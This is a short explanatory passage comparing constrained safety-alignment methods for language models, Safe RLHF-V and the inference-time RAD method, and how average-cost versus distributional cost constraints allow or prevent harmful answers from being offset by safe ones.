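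*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text. It estimates the expected cost with a moving average of the cost model's scores during training, so safe answers in one batch can offset harmful ones in another.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD (Chittepu and others, 2026), a method that constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. Under the usual form of this constraint, the new model may not exceed any level of cost more often than a reference model does, so very safe answers can't make up for very harmful ones. But the result is only as safe as the reference model, and if the comparison pools all prompts, the new model can still be more harmful on one user's prompt in exchange for being less harmful on another's.

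The 2026 paper's method leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer, so a developer can adjust the balance without retraining. A limit on expected cost would still limit only the average, whether the developer applies it during training or generation.
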